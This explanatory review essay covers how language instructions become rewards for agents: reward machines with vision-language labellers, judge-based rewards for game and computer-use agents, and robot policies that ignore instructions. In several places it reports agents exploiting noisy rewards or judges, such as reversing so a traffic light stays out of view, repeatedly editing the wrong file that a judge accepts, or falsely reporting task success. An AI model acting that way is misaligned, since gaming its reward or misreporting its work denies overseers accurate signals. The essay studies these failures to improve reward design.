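Suppose the drawer is unlocked but closed, and has a 2 per cent chance of opening at each step. The model reports an open drawer 90 per cent of the time when it is open and 5 per cent of the time when it is closed. After one positive label, the probability that the drawer is open is

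0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

The result is low because a closed drawer is so much more common that most positive labels at this point are false. If an open drawer stays open, its probability before the next label is 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.02, or about 0.28. A second positive label raises it to

0.28 × 0.90 / (0.28 × 0.90 + 0.72 × 0.05) ≈ 0.88.

The system estimates the total reward the machine would have given by now in each possible state, then averages these totals, weighted by the belief. The agent's reward is the change in that average. Opening the drawer has a reward of 1, so the average equals the belief that the drawer has been opened, and the agent receives 0.27 after the first label and 0.61 after the second. If the second label had been negative, the belief would have dropped to 0.04 and the agent would have lost 0.23, so an isolated false positive earns almost nothing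 overall.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward, equal to the change in the probability of success minus the change in the probability of failure. *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (2025) describes a system that uses Bayesian updates to track which subgoals are complete.

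*RM-VLM* can also catch a false label that doesn't fit the others. Every object on the grid has both a colour and a shape, so a "red" label without a shape label is suspicious. With the error rates above, "red" alone raises the belief that the agent has reached a red object to only 0.06, while "red" and "circle" together raise it to 0.84.

### When the same mistake repeats

The calculation treats the error in each label as independent of the one before. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this assumption can go wrong, using the example of a robot that digs for gold. The robot believes a certain cell has a 30 per cent chance of containing gold. If it treats every dig there as a separate chance, its belief that it has found gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. That is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten, but the true probability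 is still 0.3.

Agents trained with this kind of belief repeatedly dug in the same cell. In a cleaning task, they often stayed in the hall while their belief that the unseen kitchen was clean kept rising. These agents received the true reward during training and used the belief only as an input. In *RM-VLM* the belief also determines the reward, so an inflated belief would directly increase the agent's reward.

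Li and colleagues fixed the problem by training a network to predict the machine state from everything the agent had seen. The agent then did about as well as one with perfect labels, but the method needed recordings of that task labelled with the true machine states.

In the drawer example, two false positives on nearly identical pictures would raise the belief that the drawer is open to 0.88 while it is still shut. The published accuracy figures imply that the actual false-positive rate for "drawer open" was about 33 per cent, not 5 per cent. At that rate, the first positive label raises the belief to only 0.05, and it takes five positives in a row to reach 0.84. That is suitably cautious if the labels are independent. But the researchers filled in nine of every ten robot labels from neighbouring frames, so a single wrong answer could produce all five positives.

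### How the trained policies did

Most of the training was offline, meaning the policy learned from a fixed set of recordings. The same recordings can be used for every task because only the beliefs and rewards change. The policy receives the picture and the current belief.

The researchers compared this with two methods in which the vision-language model judged the whole command. One used GVL's progress scores as the reward, and the other had the model identify the first frame in which the task was complete. Another policy only imitated the recordings.

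| Task | Imitation | Progress on whole task | Completion of whole task | *RM-VLM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: three triangles in order | 22% | 31% | 14% | 100% |
| Grid: the same, repeatedly* | 34% | 21% | 9% | 100% |
| Grid: six objects, ordered by colour | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Grid: three colours, no triangles | 10% | 9% | 15% | 95% |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 60% | 63% | 73% | 98% |
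| Robot: close and lock both | 9% | 10% | 9% | 53% |
| Robot: cube in drawer | 4% | 6% | 2% | 87% |
| Robot: cube in drawer, open window | 1% | 2% | 0% | 73% |
| 3D: three boxes in order | 15% | 21% | 20% | 74% |
| 3D: six objects, ordered by colour | 25% | 15% | 25% | 74% |
| 3D: three balls, no boxes | 16% | 18% | 18% | 56% |
| 3D: ball, box, ball | 37% | 38% | 44% | 93% |

*Completed rounds as a share of those completed with perfect labels.

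*RM-VLM* did best on every task, but the comparison favors it because its policies trained with machines written by experts, while the other methods received only the command.

A separate test suggests that much of the advantage comes from memory. The researchers used GVL to score perfect runs of "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", and its scores correlated at 0.54 with the true order of the frames. When they coloured visited objects yellow, so that each picture showed what the agent had already done, the correlation rose to 0.88. It rose to 0.99 when they split each recording at the triangle and scored the halves separately. On an either-or task, which needs no memory, splitting the question made almost no difference.

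The researchers also trained policies online, where the agent learns from its own attempts, but only on the grid. They compared the results with those of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GeoGrid and whose method learns the labelling function from recordings with true labels. Labels from the vision-language model led to equally good policies.

This is a limited test of false rewards, because the small network that copied the grid labels made almost no errors. The robot labels were much worse, but those policies trained offline and couldn't seek out new situations that the labeller would get wrong. Nobody has yet tested *RM-VLM* with poor labels and an agent that can exploit them.

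### Belief tracking and the closed drawer

The experiments also included simpler ways of tracking the machine state. The choice of method hardly mattered on the grid and in the 3D room, where the labels were good, but it made a great deal of difference on the robot tasks.

| Robot task | Trust every label | Simple belief | Full belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
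| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The simple belief omits prior knowledge about which propositions can hold in each state. Both simpler versions also used machines without the extra "unlocked" steps, so the table shows the combined effect of those steps and the better belief.

A test with artificial errors on the grid gives a cleaner comparison, because all the versions used the same machine. When the researchers flipped 2 per cent of the labels in the six-object visiting task, policies that trusted every label succeeded 55 per cent of the time, while those that used the full belief succeeded 79 per cent of the time. Assuming half the true error rate did no harm, but when 5 per cent of the labels were wrong and the system assumed 10 per cent, the policy learned nothing.

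The "Close+Lock" command is the only one that requires recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, the two states the model labelled least reliably. True labels raised success from 53 to 97 per cent. However, a different learning algorithm, Flow Q-Learning, reached 92 per cent with the same image-based reward, so poor labels don't fully explain the 53 per cent. Flow Q-Learning did worse on the cube tasks, where success fell from 87 to 61 per cent and from 73 to 47 per cent.

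### What people still made by hand

*RM-VLM* needs no hand-written code to recognise an open drawer. People still supplied a good deal else:

| Part | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Commands | All twelve |
| Propositions, machines and priors | Expert versions, used for all policy training |
| Knowledge of the environment | A description of the scene and its constraints |
| Image labels | A positive and a negative example picture for each proposition |
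| Error rates | True labels for some of the recordings |
| Recordings on the grid and in the 3D room | A program that usually headed for the next object in an expert's machine |
| Choice of the final policy | Test episodes scored by true success |

The researchers checked the generated machines against the experts' versions but didn't train a policy with them. The experiments therefore support each half of the process from sentence to policy, but they didn't test the whole process in one run.

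The constraints also cover more than physics. For the 3D room, they specify when the model should add arrows to the failure state and how it should combine colours with shapes in a condition. Someone who knows reward machines has to write that advice for each new environment.

Other methods remove different parts. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) learn the automaton and the labelling function together, without any language, but they train on the environment's true reward. Parac and colleagues learn the reward machine from noisy event labels, but they need to know for certain whether each episode succeeded. When detections were right 80 per cent of the time, their agents learned to visit three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five.

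### What the Montezuma sentence would need

The model would probably turn "Get the key, but watch out for the skull" into the sparse machine that tests only for the key and the skull, because the model is instructed to leave out unstated preconditions such as the rope, the floor and the left-hand ladder.

Someone could add the route to the list of constraints, but that would mean writing the Stanford team's commands again. Alternatively, the model could propose steps from a picture of the room, as in ARM-FM, and someone could then check that an agent can follow them. Offline training would also need recordings in which someone reaches the key, because an untrained agent almost never does.

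The warnings in the twelve commands, such as "never pick up a box," leave little room for interpretation. With a vaguer warning like "watch out," someone would first have to specify that it means not to touch the skull.

Even then, false alarms would build up, because the machine can't leave the "failed" state. Suppose the labeller detects 90 per cent of touches and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of other frames, and the prior chance of a touch is one in 1,000 per step. A typical run of 500 steps without a touch contains about five false alarms. By the end, the estimated probability of failure would be about 38 per cent. Touching the skull kills the player, so a player who is still moving can't have touched it, but someone would have to add that rule to the prior.

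A single picture also isn't always enough to tell whether a proposition is true, since similar pictures can belong to different steps of a task, as Choi and colleagues point out. The machine can keep a record of a key that the player has already used, if the labeller recognised when the player picked it up. Contact with the skull is harder to detect because it has no action of its own, unlike picking up an object in the 3D room. The labeller would need the frames just before each lost life to tell whether the player touched the skull or fell.

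An agent can learn to keep the evidence for a label out of view. In a driving game from Li and colleagues' 2024 study, the camera faced forwards, so an agent that reversed into a junction couldn't see the traffic light. Agents that treated every label as certain often reversed through red lights. A labeller that could answer "unknown" would let the system leave its belief unchanged when the light is out of view, but *RM-VLM* allows only yes or no.

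## How well agents follow unrestricted language today

*RM-VLM* uses twelve commands, all written by its own research team. Other recent agents take instructions from many more people, in commercial games, desktop programs and rooms with real robots. Some of these systems also use a model's interpretation of the instruction to determine the reward. Others accept free-form language but still use hand-written code to check the results.

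### Games

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents play commercial 3D games with a keyboard and mouse, seeing only the screen. The first version learned more than 600 skills, such as "climb the ladder", according to *SIMA 2* (November 2025), the announcement of its successor. It was limited to the vocabulary of its training data. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's general model, which has a much larger vocabulary. When asked to go to a house "colored like a ripe tomato", it walks to the red one.

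*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that people supplied most of the training instructions. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, so their descriptions may include things they never set out to do. Others worked in pairs, with one person watching the screen and giving live instructions while the other played, so each instruction came before the behaviour it described.

SIMA 2 first learned to imitate these recordings and then trained with reinforcement learning. For the second stage, participants started from random points in a game and suggested tasks they could complete from there. They worded the tasks themselves, without sentence templates, but each task also needed a verification function to decide whether the agent had succeeded. In its tests on commercial games, the team used functions that read pop-up text or checked the colour of pixels, and people had to write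 each one.

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced players, though it remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. In Minecraft, which it had not trained on, it completed tasks from 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. These tasks are also hard for people new to Minecraft, who succeeded in roughly 19 per cent of first attempts on a sample of them.

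The team then tried training without verification functions in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was also new to the agent. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable from the current game state. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers whether the agent finished the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the improved agent produces the next batch.

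The team measured improvement on a fixed list of tasks such as "Extinguish the campfire". The agent initially received successful scores on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. By the end, it received them on all the tasks, and its average score exceeded that of experienced players. However, the same judge provided both the training scores and these results. The team had adjusted the rubric to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of recordings, and an agent that had learned to exploit the judge would show the same improvement.

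Better evidence comes from a test in which people gave the instructions. The team trained an agent on tasks that Gemini proposed, then told it what to do next as it worked through ASKA's technology tree. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, progress that false rewards alone could hardly have produced.

SIMA 2 still has a short memory and struggles with long tasks. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, in August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) still presented SIMA 2 as Google DeepMind's game agent and named no successor. They also described a new research partnership with the makers of EVE Online, a space game that thousands of people play in one shared world. The research will start on an offline copy of the game.

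### Computers

A person can easily see whether a slide has the right title, but writing code to check every such request is slow. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model to compare the final screenshot of each attempt with the instruction. The model judges whether the agent followed the instruction, and that judgment is the reward. The tasks come from three public benchmarks, so the benchmarks' designers chose the instructions.

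The study treats the judge as a noisy channel, one that sometimes turns a failure into a success or the reverse, and corrects the reward accordingly. A standard correction of this kind uses two error rates. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a failed attempt and b the chance that it rejects a successful one. If the verdict v is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the corrected reward is

(v − a) / (1 − a − b).

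Suppose 20% of failed attempts are judged successful (a = 0.2) and 10% of successful attempts are judged failures (b = 0.1). A verdict of success then gives a reward of 1.14, and a verdict of failure gives −0.29. The average reward is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 ≈ 0 for a failed attempt and 1 for a successful one, so the errors cancel out over many attempts.

Training on corrected rewards raised success by an average of 12.6 points over the untrained agent, and by 5.1 points over training on the raw verdicts. But a correction that uses the same two rates for every attempt can't remove the kind of error *CriticHack* found. Suppose the judge accepts 20 per cent of all failures but 60 per cent of those in which the agent edits the wrong file. Editing the wrong file still earns an average reward of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.57, which encourages the agent to keep doing it.

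A verdict on the final screenshot also does not show which actions helped. *SeekJudge* (2026) adds judgements of individual steps. Its judge searches the record of a long attempt for the relevant screenshots, then extracts evidence from them. The study used it to train UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a computer-operating model, on tasks in the presentation program Impress. With one graded score for the whole attempt, the trained agent succeeded on 33.62 per cent of test tasks. Adding the step judgements raised this to 38.84 per cent, which was also better than training on a plain yes or no.

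According to *SeekJudge*, this is the first model-generated reward to match or beat the benchmark's own rule-based reward when an agent trains on its own attempts. It is some of the best evidence that a designer can do without detection rules. It is less direct evidence for splitting a description into subtasks, because the judge rates the steps the agent took rather than subtasks listed in advance.

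### Robots that follow the scene

Robot policies can achieve high scores even when their instructions have little effect on what they do. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed this by giving four trained policies a familiar scene with several objects within reach, then changing one word of the instruction so that it named a different object in the scene. Two were vision-language-action policies, and two were world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

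| Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

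With their usual instructions, all four policies succeed more than 98 per cent of the time on these simulated tasks. That figure doesn't measure how well they follow language, because each scene in the training data normally goes with one task and a policy can work out what to do from the picture. Given an unrelated sentence in place of the whole instruction, FastWAM still completed the original task 87.0 per cent of the time. On another set of tasks, where the same scene is used for many goals, every policy succeeded 12 per cent of the time or less when given unrelated sentences.

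The policies processed the new word, since small classifiers trained on their internal activity could identify the requested object with high accuracy. But the instruction had little effect on which movement the policies chose compared with the images, and their attention often stayed on the original object.

This kind of failure would stop an agent from working through subtasks. The nine steps to the key in Montezuma's Revenge all take place in one room, so an agent that ignored the current step would have no reason to stop climbing and start jumping. Rewards can discourage this if the same movement earns a reward under one instruction and nothing under another. Relabelled attempts can also help because they pair one scene with several tasks.

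### Corrections from people and from models

Some robots use a general language model to read the instruction. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system built around Claude Opus 4.6. It writes a program that calls ready-made tools for finding objects, grasping them and planning movements. If the program fails, a person watching can say something like "grasp the cup from the top". The system then rewrites the program and stores the correction as a rule for later tasks. It uses no reward and does not train the underlying model.

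The wording of the instruction changed with every attempt. The success of π0.5 and its predecessor π0 depended on the phrasing, whereas ARCHITECT coped with the variations. The objects' positions also changed each time, so these results don't isolate the effect of wording.

A separate comparison changed only the source of the corrections. Averaged over eight tasks with ten attempts each, ARCHITECT succeeded 81 per cent of the time after corrections from an expert and 38 per cent after corrections from a vision-language model. The source made no difference for putting a banana on a plate or a block in a basket. But on three harder tasks, including one in which the banana lay under a cloth, ARCHITECT never succeeded with the model's corrections, while it succeeded in 70 to 80 per cent of attempts with the expert's.

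π0.5 averaged 36 per cent on the same tasks, but it received no corrections, so its lower score says little about whether writing programs is the better approach. The comparison between the two kinds of correction is fairer. It is a warning for systems such as CRAFT and Lee and colleagues' reward designer, in which a model has to watch a failure and explain what went wrong.

In a study with six participants, stored corrections also reduced the need for new ones. People needed an average of 4.67 corrections per trial when the system started from nothing, and 0.83 when it had the rules from their previous task.

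### When a planner words the steps differently

A robot may receive its steps from another model instead of a person. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Fable 5 to view a simulated kitchen and write the full list of steps for a task. A smaller, faster policy carried them out, while a separate vision-language model monitored progress and triggered each move to the next step. This monitoring provided no reward, because the policy had learned from demonstrations.

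The researchers then had Fable 5 reword its own steps. "Open up the cabinet", for example, became "Grasp the cabinet door handles and swing the doors open." With the reworded steps, the success rate of a policy trained with one description per subtask fell from 39.2 to 35.0 per cent.

That difference is about ten episodes out of 240, from a single training run. Rewording the steps of two other planners changed the same policy's success by −1.3 and +0.4 points. Switching to another planner made a larger difference. The policy succeeded only 32.5 per cent of the time with steps from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those steps may also have differed in content or order.

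Kim and colleagues tested two ways of making the training language more varied. The first described each demonstration at three levels, from the whole task ("Place the apple and banana from the cabinet into the bowl") down to single movements ("lift the apple"). The second used several descriptions at the same level. These described the arm's movements or the objects' destinations, or were phrased as a short command or a conversational request.

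| Language used in training | Success, original steps | Success, reworded steps |
|---|---|---|
| One description per subtask | 39.2% | 35.0% |
| Three levels of detail | 44.6% | 40.0% |
| Several wordings | 41.7% | 40.8% |
| Both | 49.2% | 48.3% |

Training on several wordings made the policy less sensitive to rewording. Adding levels of detail raised success but did not change that sensitivity. Combining the two also improved success in a second run, and average success over both runs rose from 38.1 to 48.5 per cent. In a separate test of single movements, a policy trained on all three levels followed "move the arm down" 78 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for one trained only on subtasks.

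Rewording the instruction for the same demonstration probably wouldn't fix the failure that Jiang and colleagues found, because the scene would still appear with only one task. The policy would learn more ways of asking for the original object. To learn that the noun matters, it needs examples where a different noun calls for a different movement in the same scene.

### Reading the sentence and acting on it

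If a general model can already interpret "Get the key, but watch out for the skull", it could play the game directly, and nobody would have to split the sentence, write a reward or train an agent.

Two studies from late 2026 make this a serious objection. AMP1, from Apple, gives a general model camera images, a Python interpreter and direct control of a robot's gripper, with no demonstrations or training for the task. The model looks at the scene, writes a few lines of code to move the arm, checks the result and continues. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) tested AMP1 on RoboLab, the benchmark that Xu and Wu used to study what instructions leave out. RoboLab's designers wrote a default, a vague and a specific instruction for each of the 120 tasks.

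| Controller | Default | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon | 85.6% | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 28.4% | – |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 15.2% | – |

AMP1's success varied by about three points across the instructions. Vague wording reduced the successes of FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model, by a third and those of π0.5 by almost half. AMP1 uses depth images and exact camera positions, but it still succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time with colour images alone. The choice of model mattered far more. With Opus 4.5, an older Claude model, the full system succeeded only 35.2 per cent of the time.

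In the other study, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents a much longer task. They put the agents in a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, without giving them a list of steps, assigned roles or rewards. The agents wrote 2,783 short programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, at a cost of about $520 at list prices.

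The agents found the missing steps by themselves. About 21 hours in, one agent realised that crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The agents also posted rules for one another, such as approaching the dragon only while it perches. These notes changed their later behaviour, as rewards do in training.

This was a single run, at the Easy setting, of a game that people have written an enormous amount about. The agents also played through a software library that reports the player's position, health and inventory as text, and no such library exists for Montezuma's Revenge.

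An agent that acts directly must still detect when it has finished. In the Minecraft run, one agent's program falsely reported success, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later. Another agent reported coming back with supplies one second after burning to death, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction. On one set of robot tasks, AMP1 judged that it had succeeded in almost all the episodes that the benchmark counted as failures. Some of the benchmark's verdicts depended on details that the instruction left out, such as which side of a stove is the front. Without a reward, there is no danger of training on such mistakes, but the agent can still stop too early.

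### The case for training anyway

Speed is the best-supported reason to train a policy. On a real robot, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 49 for FLUX 3 Action and 30 for π0.5. But AMP1's successful trials took 280 seconds on average, and the robot spent 211 of those waiting for the model. The other two averaged 44 and 62 seconds, partly because they succeeded mainly on easier tasks. On one task where AMP1 and FLUX both succeeded every time, AMP1 took 94 seconds and FLUX took 20. AMP1 also can't change a movement once it has started, so it would be a poor choice for catching something that slips.

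In an Atari emulator the game can pause while the model thinks, so slowness matters less there than price. If a general model and a trained policy succeed equally often, training is cheaper once the number of attempts exceeds

training cost / (cost per attempt with the general model − cost per attempt with the policy).

If training costs $2,000, the general model costs $5 per attempt and the trained policy costs one cent per attempt, training pays for itself after about 400 attempts. Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a given capability falls roughly tenfold each year. If the general model's cost fell to 50 cents per attempt, breaking even would take about 4,100 attempts, so the cost argument for training may weaken quickly.

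Some skills also need practice. The SIMA Team found that Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay completed only 3.2 to 7.0 per cent of its game tasks, despite considerable work on the prompts. Those were 2025 models sending keyboard and mouse commands. Newer models that act through code do much better, but practice still helps them. On 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, AMP1 with Opus 5.5 succeeded 26.4 per cent of the time at first and 84.1 per cent after up to 48 practice episodes per task. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers ran the practice five times for each task and tested the most successful run.

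In one of these tasks, the robot had to stand a mahjong tile upright at the end of a row. The instruction left out the requirement that the tile also be the right way up. The agent learned this rule from the reward by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one, and wrote it down. After another round of practice, it succeeded every time.

However, AMP1 practised by keeping notes and code, without changing the model's weights, and it received only a success or failure signal at the end of each episode. The result is good evidence that practice and an accurate final reward help, but it is not evidence for rewarding the steps in between. Those rewards matter most when an agent would otherwise almost never succeed, so a general model that already succeeds a quarter of the time needs them less.

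A general model can also help train a faster policy. Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a real robot and record its successes on four tasks, such as folding a cloth and closing a lid. A small policy trained on 20 human and 20 Astra demonstrations per task succeeded in 41 of 80 trials, the same as one trained on 40 human demonstrations. The researchers didn't test the 20 human demonstrations alone, so it isn't clear how much the Astra demonstrations helped. When Astra also gave the small policy instructions during the task, success rose to 52 of 80, and successful trials took about 40 to 60 per cent less time than when Astra moved the arm itself.

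In that experiment, the general model served as a teacher, giving demonstrations and instructions. The best evidence on using it as a judge that gives rewards comes from computer-use agents, where the judge's rewards worked as well as the benchmark's rules, and from RoboStep and other robot systems, where the results are more mixed. None of these studies compared a general model with a policy trained on rewarded subtasks using the same free-form descriptions, so choosing between them still depends on separate measurements of speed, price and success.
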